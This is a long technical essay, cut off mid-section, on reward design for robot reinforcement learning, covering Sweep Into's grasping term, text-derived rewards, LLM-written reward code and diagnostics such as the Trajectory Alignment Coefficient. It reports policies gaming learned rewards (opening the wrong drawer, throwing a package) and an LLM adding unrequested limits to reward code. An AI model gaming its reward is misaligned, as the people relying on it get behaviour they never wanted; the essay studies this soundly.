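A label records which image has the higher reward, but not how much higher. A cube in the hole scores 10 and a gripped cube scores 2.97, but the label would be the same if the scores were 2.98 and 2.97. An arm trained directly on the hand-written reward would get more than three times as much reward for success as for a good grip, whereas the gap for an arm trained on labels depends on what the reward model happens to learn.

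Labels on longer clips would keep some of this information. Suppose an arm pushes the cube for 30 steps at a reward of about 0.7 per step, then leaves it in the hole for 20 steps at 10 per step. The clip's total is about 221, compared with 145 for 50 steps of gripping the cube at the start. The clip with the push is ranked higher, so the pushing gets credit. If the reward for success were only 3 per step, the total would be about 81 and the clip would be ranked lower. Wang and colleagues used single images, so each image of the push would be ranked below an image of the grip, whatever happened later.

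The spacing between learned rewards can overvalue gripping. Wang and colleagues' reward model keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Suppose the stored images show three scenes equally often: the cube in the hole, the cube gripped at the start, and the hand away from the cube. The benchmark gives these scenes rewards of 10, 2.90 and 0.58. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that can distinguish the scenes fits the labels best when it gives the scenes rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

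Suppose an arm that has gripped the cube can either hold it for the rest of a long episode or try to sweep it into the hole. If the attempt fails, it loses the cube. The arm should try if its chance of success is above 25% under the benchmark's reward, but above 50% under the learned reward. If the stored images show the hand away from the cube twice as often as the cube in the hole, the learned reward's threshold rises to 74%, because fewer labels separate success from gripping. Early in training, the arm could then earn more learned reward by holding the cube, even where the benchmark's reward would favour an attempt.

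This is a plausible mechanism for the fourth premise, and it attributes much of the harm to the conversion of rewards into labels. Training directly on the hand-written reward would help check this, and Wang and colleagues did so in an appendix, using SAC with the full hand-written reward and, separately, with a sparse reward of 1 for success. They report that RL-VLM-F's final performance matched that of the hand-written reward on most tasks, but they don't discuss Sweep Into separately.

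If direct training solves Sweep Into reliably, the grasping term is harmless until a program turns the reward into labels; otherwise, the reward itself is at fault. Yu, Quillen and colleagues found that SAC could learn all 50 Meta-World tasks "to some degree" from the hand-written rewards, in three runs per task. The grasping term therefore doesn't prevent learning, though it may still slow it down or lower the final success rate.

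### A reward model that couldn't see the gripper

The mechanism above requires a reward model that can distinguish a gripped cube from a free one, and the reward model in this experiment probably couldn't. Wang and colleagues removed the robot from the images so that the VLM would focus on the object. Their description suggests that the reward model trained on the benchmark's labels received the same images, although they explicitly mention image-based reward learning only for the two methods that used a VLM. If it did, the labels depended on something the images didn't show, because the program that computed the labels used the gripper's real position.

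A reward model trained this way can't reward gripping itself, because it can't distinguish two images with the cube in the same place, even if the arm is holding the cube in only one of them. But the grasping term can still cause harm by making the labels inconsistent.

If the arm is gripping the cube in half the images at each distance, the four possible pairings of a near scene with a far scene in the table are equally likely. The program ranks the near cube higher in all of them except the one where the near cube is barely gripped and the far cube is well gripped. The reward model would still learn that nearer is better, but a quarter of the labels from these comparisons would be wrong.

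The result is worse if the arm grips the cube more often when the cube is far from the hole. Suppose the arm is gripping the cube in 80% of the images far from the hole but only 20% of those near it, because it usually pushes the cube there. The far cube then wins 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to assign higher reward to cubes that are farther from the hole.

If the gripper was invisible, the grasping term could still be responsible, but by making the labels contradictory rather than by teaching the arm to grip. Removing the robot from the images would then be partly responsible too, because a reward model that could see the gripper might have learned separate rewards for gripping and for progress. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the failed arms gripped the cube, which would be useful evidence.

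### Other differences between the two sets of labels

Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object in all three Meta-World tasks. The hand-written reward favors approaching the cube, because G rises as the hand lines up with it, whereas the text goal gives no reward for approaching. Starting nearby removes much of that advantage. This can explain why the text goal did no worse than the hand-written reward, but not why it did better. The starting position may also have made accidental grips more common, so that more of the early labels depended on grasping.

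The wording of the text goal may also have mattered. The goals for the other Meta-World tasks were "to open the drawer" and "to move the soccer ball into the goal". The goal for Sweep Into specified a distance to minimise, which gave the VLM a clear way to compare two images in which the cube was still outside the hole. An engineer could write the same measure in one line of code, so the advantage may have come from using distance to measure progress rather than from using text.

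The VLM could also answer −1 instead of choosing an image, and the program would then drop the pair. An accurate VLM would do this if the cube was in the same place in both images. The hand-written reward would nearly always favour one of them, because the gripper had moved. Early in training, when the arm rarely moves the cube, most of the benchmark's labels would therefore have depended on the gripper's position. This difference between the two sets of labels is closely tied to the grasping term, but dropping pairs in which the cube hadn't moved might correct much of it without changing the reward.

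Wang and colleagues suggested that the reward learned from text might reflect the true goal better. One of their own checks is evidence against this. They calculated the learned reward, averaged over three reward models, throughout a successful attempt by an expert policy. The reward was highest when the task was closest to completion in Open Drawer and Soccer, but not in Sweep Into, and it was noisy on all three tasks. The arm still learned Sweep Into, so a reward doesn't have to be very accurate to work. This makes it harder to assume that an inaccuracy in the hand-written reward caused the lower success.

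The test of the VLM's accuracy can't settle the question either, because it counted a label as correct when it agreed with the hand-written reward. The VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones on every task. Its accuracy rose with the difference in progress between the images, most clearly in pole balancing, Open Drawer and Soccer. A less regular pattern in Sweep Into could mean that the VLM made more mistakes, or that it rightly preferred nearer cubes and the test counted those labels as incorrect because they disagreed with the hand-written reward.

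### Soccer has a grasping term too

Soccer offers a partial test that Wang and colleagues didn't discuss. The robot only has to push a ball into a goal, yet the hand-written reward includes a grasping score. If any unnecessary grasping term were enough to spoil the labels, the text goal should have performed better than the hand-written reward in Soccer too, but it only matched it.

The formulas that Yu, Quillen and colleagues published suggest a reason. In Soccer, the reward adds the grasping and progress scores, so a ball that moves towards the goal earns the full reward for progress even if the robot isn't gripping it. With the same scores as before, a well-gripped ball far from the goal earns 3 × 0.9 + 6.5 × 0.2 = 4.0, and a barely gripped ball nearer the goal earns 3 × 0.1 + 6.5 × 0.6 = 4.2, so the program would favour the barely gripped ball.

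| Task | Hand-written reward before success | Text goal compared with benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | 5 × closeness of the drawer to its target + 5 × closeness of the hand to the handle | About equal |
| Soccer | 3G + 6.5P | About equal |
| Sweep Into | 2G + 6H(G, P) | Better |

The text goal did better only in Sweep Into, the one task of the three where the reward for progress depends on the grip. This supports the narrower suspicion that the harm comes from this gate and not just from a bonus for grasping. But Sweep Into is also the only task whose text goal named a distance, which could explain the result equally well.

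### Later results on Sweep Into

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested RL-VLM-F on the same three Meta-World tasks. They used a newer model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, but allowed only 10,000 queries and ran each method three times. RL-VLM-F did well on the drawer task and struggled on the others, including Sweep Into. So even the good result for the text goal may depend on the set-up.

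Luu and colleagues' own method has the VLM rate one attempt at a time instead of comparing two. On Sweep Into, two rating levels worked better than three or four. They attribute this to the task, in which the cube is either in the hole or not. Text-based feedback can therefore work without expressing the goal as a distance.

Luu and colleagues also trained arms directly on the benchmark's reward. The two tasks they singled out as wins for their method over the environment's own reward were household tasks from another simulator, where that reward was sparse. They did not report such a win for Sweep Into. This fits the idea that the hand-written reward works better when the arm receives its actual values, and it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who compared the text goal with labels computed from the reward.

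A study closer to the original comparison suggests the opposite. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label images from the three tasks and, like Wang and colleagues, ran comparison experiments with labels from the benchmark's reward. They drew the gripper's path on each image and added a term to the reward model's training that accounts for the current policy's performance. Success rates were around 80%, compared with below 50% for a method adapted from RL-VLM-F. They describe this as narrowing the gap to the results from the benchmark's labels, not surpassing them.

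Singh and colleagues started the arm in a random position, sometimes outside the camera's view. The arm then has to find the cube first, and the hand-written reward helps with this while a goal about the cube and the hole does not. One would expect the reversal if the nearby start had helped the text goal in the original experiment. But they also changed the VLM and the images, so the starting position may not be the reason.

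Cao and colleagues used labels from the hand-written reward. On their Meta-World tasks, which included Sweep Into, learning from the labels alone did clearly worse than learning from both the labels and a simple distance-based reward. Their labels compared clips, not single images, and their reward model received the gripper's position, so the worse results cannot be explained by information missing from single images or by an invisible gripper. A bias towards grasping could have contributed, but the researchers didn't train on labels without the grasping term or on labels from a text goal.

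None of these later studies reproduces the gap that Wang and colleagues found, but they don't rule it out either, because each changed several parts of the experiment at once.

### An experiment that would decide

The most useful test would change only the formula that produces the labels and keep RL-VLM-F's images, starting positions, number of labels and learning algorithm. It wouldn't need a VLM. The earlier example with two cubes shows why the grasping score must be removed from both terms.

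| Formula for the labels | Far cube, well gripped | Near cube, barely gripped | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G + 6H(G, P) | 2.97 | 0.76 | Far |
| 6H(G, P) | 1.17 | 0.56 | Far |
| 8P | 1.6 | 4.8 | Near |

Deleting only 2G, the direct reward for a grip, leaves the wrong label in place. A researcher who tried only this change might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the grasping term was harmless. In all three versions, the reward should still be 10 when the cube is in the hole.

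If arms trained on the 8P labels match those trained on the VLM's labels, and both beat arms trained on the original formula, the grasping score is very likely the cause. If the 8P labels do no better than the original ones, something else must be the cause, perhaps the pairs that the VLM left unlabeled. The experimenter could check this by dropping every pair where the cube is in the same place in both.

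Running each version with the robot visible and then invisible would show how the original labels cause harm. If they hurt performance only when the reward model can see the gripper, the arm is probably learning to grip for its own sake, and failed episodes should often end with the cube in the gripper. If they hurt performance only when the gripper is invisible, contradictory labels are the more likely cause. Training directly on the original reward and on the 8P version, both with 10 for success, would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the labels.

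Five runs of each version may be too few. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible when some runs solve the task and others never do. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard error of 19 points, so a real gap of 25 points could easily go undetected. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 9.5 points. The extra runs would require only more simulation time, because a program can compute all the labels.

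## What a text goal removes and what it adds

Wang and colleagues' one-line goal for Sweep Into mentions a cube, a hole and a distance, but no gripper. To produce a reward, a program has to turn that sentence into a number for each state, and the conversion can add preferences that the sentence doesn't contain. Researchers mainly do this by measuring how similar an image of the scene is to the sentence, having a vision-language model judge the images, or having a language model write the reward function as code.

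### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one neural network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and training on captioned pictures made the vectors for a picture and its caption similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The simplest reward is the similarity between the vectors for the current camera image and the goal sentence.

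Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, also compare the current image with the first image of the episode. Their score for an image s is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × sim(s, goal sentence) − 0.3 × sim(s, first image).

If opening a drawer raises the similarity to the goal sentence from 0.22 to 0.28 and lowers the similarity to the first image from 1 to 0.9, the score rises by 0.072. Of that, 0.042 comes from the goal sentence and 0.030 from the change in the scene. A robot that knocked over a lamp would also earn reward for changing the scene. The goal sentence contains no grasping term, but the formula has its own term that rewards any visible change.

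Zhang and colleagues tested the score on images from six successful simulated episodes, at four stages between the start and the finished task. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between stages. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 13 rises would occur about 5% of the time. The final image scored higher than the first in all six episodes, but the score's comparison with the first image makes this result easier to get, because that image matches itself perfectly. The score best tracked large changes, such as a drawer opening. In a peg-insertion task, the peg measured only about 7 pixels in the shrunken image that CLIP receives, so the score barely changed when the peg was partly inserted.

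A text goal removes a grasping term only if no other part of the reward includes one. Zhang and colleagues added their signal to the simulator's hand-written dense reward. A four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster than with the hand-written reward alone, but every hand-written term remained. The signal also includes a bonus at every step for a high score, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover it. CLIP's training could also introduce a preference for grips if most pictures with captions about opening drawers show a hand on the handle, and an engineer couldn't find that preference by reading the code.

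Adding a similarity reward can also make an agent perform worse than adding no reward. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a survival game called Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent follows instructions on a grid. The agents received a sparse reward for reaching goals, and an added reward when their behaviour resembled the current line of a written walkthrough. Agents trained with two versions of this added reward scored 41% and 49% lower than an agent with a bonus for exploring, while an agent with no added reward scored 28% lower.

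Huang and colleagues blame *false positives*, which are rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high when the researchers negated an instruction, reversed a recording or swapped the order of two steps.

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of error by building an accurate reward from the game's internal data, then either removing some of the correct rewards or adding one-off rewards of 0.1 in the wrong places. The added rewards did more harm, because they drew the agent somewhere useless instead of leaving it to keep searching. Huang and colleagues warn that the long tasks and very sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm. They also tested games, not robot arms.

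A stricter reward helped in some games. Huang and colleagues gave a single reward when the similarity passed a high threshold, and reduced it for instructions that the model seemed to mark as fulfilled too often. For one of the two versions, the Minigrid score rose from 12.4 to 37.5, but the Crafter score fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

### A model's judgement of the attempt

A vision-language model can choose between two images, as in Wang and colleagues' method, or rate a whole attempt. It can also describe a scene in words, which another program compares with the goal. When Zhang and colleagues tried such descriptions, the model often reported progress that had not happened, such as calling a peg that lay on the table "partially inserted". They then told the model to list only completed actions and offered the phrase "No actions completed" for doubtful cases. The model used that phrase for every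 image, so the reward never rose.

Researchers have since trained models to score robot videos. One, Robometer, receives eight frames and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used these estimates as the reward for a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer stood partly open. They recorded a wrong-object failure when the arm did not open the middle drawer but pulled the upper drawer out at least another 20 millimetres. For comparison, they trained the same policies on the simulator's own measure of task completion.

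The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points. One starting policy had only supervised training, while the other had already been trained on learned rewards.

| Starting policy | Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Supervised only | Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Already trained on learned rewards | Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
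| Already trained on learned rewards | Task completion | +13.3 | −1.6 |

When training started from the second policy, the Robometer reward produced 5.3 points more wrong-object failures than the task-completion reward (calculated before rounding; 95% interval about 2.5 to 8.1). The success rate also rose 4.9 points less with Robometer. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen it improve with either reward.

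Checking Robometer's overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either. For attempts by the supervised policy, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. The figure was only 54% when the failures were limited to wrong-object ones. The overall figure was high because there were many other failures, and most of them made little progress and scored low.

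Luo and colleagues explain the harm with a formula for training that rewards high scores but also penalises moving far from the starting policy. Under the best policy for this combined objective,

new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β),

where a smaller β allows a larger change. The supervised policy began with 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. Their average scores were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome, a β of 0.5 would give 29.7% successes and 22.9% wrong-object failures. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%. Training on Robometer turned low-scoring failures into whatever scored higher, including the wrong drawer.

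When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently reflected whether a drawer was opening, but not which one. Rewarding the wrong drawer resembles the effect of an extra term in a hand-written reward function, except that there is no line of code to delete.

The problem also occurred on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the supervised policy, 24.2% with policies trained on Robometer, and 10.0% with policies trained on task completion. RoboReward-8B, another model that scores robot videos, caused the same problem in simulation.

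The formula needs only attempts by the starting policy, so it can also predict harm before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The researchers then changed the reward. After each attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score them. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9.

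### Reward code written by a language model

Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short instruction and a Python description of the simulator. The description listed the objects, the robot's parts and functions, such as one that checks whether the gripper is holding something. In the *zero-shot* setting, GPT-4 wrote the reward function from these alone. In the *few-shot* setting, it also received an instruction and expert reward code from a similar task. A program ran the code and returned any error messages so that GPT-4 could fix the errors. This ensured that the code ran without errors, but not that it rewarded the right thing.

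Reward functions generated from a text goal can easily include extra terms too. Xie and colleagues print two generated reward functions for each of six ManiSkill2 tasks. All 12 reward the gripper for approaching the object, and the six for lifting a cube, carrying a cube and turning on a faucet also reward a grasp. A two-fingered gripper has to grasp a cube to lift or carry it, but it can turn on the faucet by pushing the handle. The expert reward code for the faucet task has no grasping term.

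Suppose the faucet handle has to turn 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. The table compares two scenes under the three reward functions. It treats the distance between gripper and handle as zero and ignores action penalties and motion rewards.

| Scene | Expert code | Zero-shot code | Few-shot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle gripped but not turned | 1.11 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| Handle pushed nine-tenths of the way without a grip | 3.41 | −0.07 | 1.00 |

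The zero-shot code adds 0.2 for a grasp but rewards turning regardless. The few-shot code adds 1 for a grasp and rewards partial turning only while the grasp lasts, the same kind of gate as in Sweep Into. The few-shot code is the only one of the three that favours a gripped but unturned handle. Xie and colleagues found that the arm learned better from the zero-shot code, which they attribute to the freedom to use one side of the gripper. This supports the suspicion that a gate does more harm than a simple grasping bonus. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the few-shot code also withholds the success reward until the robot is nearly still.

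The language model probably copied some terms and weights from hand-written code. GPT-4's few-shot code for Lift Cube uses the experts' weights for Pick Cube, and vice versa. It gives 1 for a grasp and 5 for success in Lift Cube, and 0.25 and 2.25 in Pick Cube. The example in each task's prompt most likely came from the other task. Xie and colleagues suggest that the good result on Pick Cube shows a language model's potential to tune weights, but copying is a simpler explanation.

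Generated code can also leave out a term that an expert included. In Open Cabinet Door, the expert code rewards the hand for closing around the handle and for turning to a suitable angle to grasp it. The few-shot code omits both terms, and the robot learned faster from it. The missing grasping terms may not be the cause, however. The few-shot code also omits the expert's final stage, bringing the door to rest, and Xie and colleagues attribute the faster learning to that. The zero-shot code for the same task has an odd new term that adds 1 to the reward at every step in which the handle is still, even if the robot has never touched the door. The robot learned to open the door anyway, perhaps because the simulator counts slow movement as stillness.

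In Stack Cube, a grasping term caused trouble even though the task requires a grasp. The robot has to put one cube on another and let go. The first version of the generated code gave the robot 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 per step once it had let go, so letting go earned more over a long episode. But if the gripper opened before the cube had settled, the reward dropped to about 1. The trained robot stacked the cube and kept holding it. After a person described the problem, GPT-4 added a reward for releasing the cube, and the robot sometimes succeeded. A second round of feedback made it more reliable.

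A language model can also add unnecessary limits to a reward. Cao and colleagues asked one to write a reward for a simulated walking task. The code used forward speed, upright posture and torso height, which were the right quantities. But it also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though the task treats neither as a mistake. They found that this reward favoured not walking at all. They deliberately did not revise the code after training, so they tested only a first draft.

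An engineer can read reward code and remove a term that rewards grasping, but the code can still measure the wrong thing precisely. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) cautions that writing rewards as code moves much of the difficulty into dividing up the task and choosing what to measure.

### Results against hand-written rewards

In 2023, Xie and colleagues compared generated and expert reward code on ten Meta-World and seven ManiSkill2 tasks. The generated code did about as well as the expert code or better on 13 of the 17. On four of those, it did better: it had a higher success rate on Pick Cube and Drawer Open, and it led to faster learning on Open Cabinet Door and Handle Press. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for the expert code and kept those settings for the generated code, which makes the result more impressive. Sweep Into was one of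 the 17 tasks but not one of these four, so the experiment does not provide a second case of text beating the benchmark's reward on that task.

*Eureka*, also from 2023, replaced the single draft with a search. A language model writes several reward functions, and an agent trains on each. The language model then receives statistics on each part of the best reward function and writes new versions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach matched or surpassed expert rewards on standard tasks, but often produced policies that reached the goal while ignoring parts of the instruction.

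Lee and colleagues' own system, Reward Design Agent, has a vision-language model divide the instruction into subtasks, watch videos of the trained policies and score each subtask. It then revises both the subtasks and the reward code. They ran it and Eureka with the same model, GPT-5, and the same amount of training on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. GPT-4.1 rated how well the resulting behaviour followed the instruction, a measure they call alignment. All figures in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

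| Reward | Alignment, ManiSkill | Success, ManiSkill | Alignment, HumanoidBench | Success, HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The automated methods had more attempts at each task than the engineers' rewards did. Over five rounds, each method tried 20 reward functions per ManiSkill task and 40 per HumanoidBench task, and kept the best. On two of the tasks, Reward Design Agent's average success rose from 0.20 with one candidate per round to 1.0 with eight. Part of its lead over the hand-written rewards may come from picking the best of many candidates rather than from starting with text. The comparison with Eureka is fairer because both methods had the same number of attempts.

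Lee and colleagues measured success and alignment separately, and a humanoid task shows why. The instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. A policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target, which counted as a success. Eureka's statistics couldn't reveal the throw because they included no video. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to Eureka, average alignment on this task and one other rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

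Video analysis can create extra terms too. Under an early reward from Reward Design Agent, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package to push it. The printed instruction doesn't mention hands, but the model's list of subtasks included placing both hands on the package, so the revised code rewarded forward motion only if both hands were touching it. A person who wanted natural movement might well have asked for this condition. The alignment rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the revisions. However, one vision-language model guided the changes and another rated them, so the increase may simply reflect a bias common to both models about how a humanoid should push. Ratings by people would be better evidence that the revisions improved alignment.

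Srivastava, Wang and colleagues used human ratings to evaluate *ROSETTA* (2026), a system that turns a person's casual comment on a robot's behaviour into new reward code. They measured whether the person was more satisfied afterwards, whether robotics experts thought the code matched the comment, and how often the trained policy achieved the goal in the code. The last measure shows how easy the reward is to optimise, but a policy can score highly on it while pursuing a goal the person never wanted.

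Over 116 comments, ROSETTA's success rate averaged 87%, people were more satisfied 86% of the time, and experts scored the code at 78%. A version without the step that interprets vague comments was easier to optimise but satisfied people less. It often made only small changes to the previous reward, so the robot kept doing well at roughly the old task. ROSETTA also satisfied people more than Eureka and Text2Reward did after a single comment, but those two methods are designed for several rounds of feedback on a fixed goal. ROSETTA did not beat them on comments that only corrected the robot.

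### Whether a shorter goal is safer

A short text goal gives a designer fewer places to put an unwanted term, but it also leaves out limits that the designer would want and didn't think to write down. Suppose the goal is for a cube to be in a hole, and the reward is 1 for every step it stays there. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, an arm that pushes the cube gently and always gets it in after 50 steps has a return of 60.5. An arm that strikes the cube hard can get it in after 10 steps. If that works only 70% of the time and gets no reward otherwise, its expected return is 63.3, which is higher even though this arm fails more often and may damage the cube.

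In a similar example from Xie and colleagues, a person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both work, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. Their instruction for Meta-World's drawer task was "Open a drawer by its handle", while Wang and colleagues wrote only "to open the drawer". As with reward terms, whether the extra three words help depends on what the person wants. They are a sensible precaution if the drawer is somebody's furniture, but an unnecessary restriction if any opened drawer will do.

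People add intermediate steps to text goals for the same reason that engineers add them to rewards. In Xie and colleagues' example, "clean up the desk" is harder to learn than an instruction to pick up the items and put them in a drawer. The longer instruction gives the robot steps it can make progress on, but it rules out other ways of tidying. In another test, they asked a simulated four-legged robot to lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up, and a person had to watch the result and correct it.

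Two descriptions of the same result can lead to different rewards. Zhang and colleagues worded one goal as "The cabinet drawer is fully open" instead of as an instruction to open the drawer by pulling the handle. When they worded goals as actions, models that described the images tended to repeat the goal's words before the robot had done anything, so the similarity score was too high from the start.

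Adding the missing limits to the text helps only if the conversion to a reward preserves them. The instruction for the humanoid included keeping contact with the package, but Eureka's policy threw it. Similarity rewards are especially unsuitable for limits such as "do not damage the drawer", because Huang and colleagues found that negating an instruction barely affected the scores. Reward code can express limits more directly. When a person told ROSETTA that a robot was moving much too fast, the generated code subtracted 0.5 from the reward at each step where the speed exceeded 0.02. The person wanted a slower robot, so this penalty isn't an extra term. But a language model chose both numbers, and if the penalty is too large, the robot may learn to stay still.

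## Finding and correcting extra terms

A designer who suspects an extra term can check for one in several ways, some of which don't require training an agent. Correcting the reward is more demanding because it requires a success signal during training, comparisons from a person or a model, or both.

### Return against success

The easiest check is to compare the returns of several policies with how well they do the task. If the reward function suits the task, policies that succeed should get higher returns than policies that fail. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends scripting policies that exploit a suspected loophole and plotting each part of the reward separately.

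The table applies this to Sweep Into, using the reward in the benchmark's code, episodes of 500 steps and a γ of 0.99. As before, the arm earns about 0.6 per step while pushing the cube, 2.9 while holding it at the start and 10 once the cube is in the hole.

| Scripted policy | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cube in after 50 steps | 622 | Yes |
| Grips the cube and keeps still | 288 | No |
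| Pushes the cube in after 200 steps | 179 | Yes |
| Leaves the cube alone | 58 | No |

Holding the cube earns more reward than a slow but successful push. The direct reward for grasping, 2G, supplies about 199 of the 288 points, so plotting each reward term separately would help identify the cause.

The textbook also suggests calculating the correlation between return and task performance. A low value suggests a problem with the reward, but a high value doesn't rule one out, because the correlation may not hold in unusual conditions. For the four policies in the table, the correlation is 0.54, which looks acceptable even though the reward ranks a failure above a success.

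A program can run a similar check during training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a check that warns when the average reward in a short trial run is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The paper treats the warning as a rule of thumb, not proof, and reports false alarms in some environments. A robot arm that has learned a necessary grasp but not yet the rest of the task could easily trigger a false alarm. The 0.5 threshold also works only for rewards of a certain scale.

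### Removing one term at a time

A more direct test is to delete a term, retrain and compare success rates. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for every term in the reward function of a robot that rolls an injured person over. It tested each policy 100 times on each of five body models to find out whether the deleted term was necessary for the task, necessary for safety or redundant.

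Removing some of the terms raised the robot's reward. Without the penalty for force, for example, the robot earned more by using far more force on the patient. A designer who looked only at the reward would have dropped a penalty for something people really wanted to avoid. Removing the penalty for jerky movement hardly changed the safety figures, but the robot completed the task less often and its force could change suddenly.

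A removal test can also show that training depends on a term. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a simulated human arm had to press one of several coloured buttons. Without either the reward for getting closer or the bonus for completing the task, success stayed below 25%. With both, it was nearly perfect under most of the effort penalties tested. But a term can help training and still be extra. If deleting the grasping term lowered success on Sweep Into, that would show that the arm had needed some guidance, not that the task requires a grasp.

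The test requires many training runs. With eight terms and five runs of each version, it takes 45, including five with the full reward. It can also miss terms that do the same job, because when one is removed, the other may make up for it.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that needs no training and no perfect reward for comparison. A person ranks some recorded attempts, a program ranks the same attempts by return, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) measures how well the two rankings agree:

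TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that have equal returns but that the person doesn't consider equal, and Y is the number that only the person considers equal. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a car that can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0 or crash for −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

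For the four Sweep Into policies, suppose a person ranks the fast push first and the slow push second, and considers the other two equally useless. The person's ranking and the reward function's ranking agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on one, the slow push and the held cube. The last pair is tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 3 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55.

A designer can then change the formula, recalculate the returns of the same recordings and see whether agreement improves. The table shows this check for the three formulas in the proposed Sweep Into experiment, which all give a reward of 10 for success. The last column adds a fifth recording, in which the arm pushes the cube halfway and leaves it there. The person ranks this recording below both successes and above the two attempts in which the cube never moved.

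| Reward before success | TAC, four recordings | TAC, five recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2G + 6H(G, P) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 6H(G, P) | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 8P | 1 | 1 |

With only four recordings, deleting 2G seems to solve almost the whole problem. But the half-finished push shows that the remaining term still favours a gripped cube that hasn't moved, so the choice of recordings matters a great deal. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the behaviour varies. In their test environment, scores from 12 recordings correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

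They also proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient over endless episodes, as long as the attempts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. This kind of bonus, which can't change the best policy, therefore doesn't count against the reward.

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried the coefficient on a small grid game in which the agent has to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. In each round, a participant chose between two reward functions, and the researchers checked which one trained better agents. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficient with a chart of the rankings. Their rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 when they had the coefficient without the chart. The conditions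 favoured the coefficient, though, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance score and so had none of the mistakes a person might make.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study with a harder task, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. The coefficient measured how well a reward agreed with one researcher's by-eye comparisons of pairs of landings. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

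Participants still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. They could tell from the score that something was wrong, but not which weight to change. The researchers leave the search for the misaligned part of a reward to future work.

### Keeping the terms under a constraint

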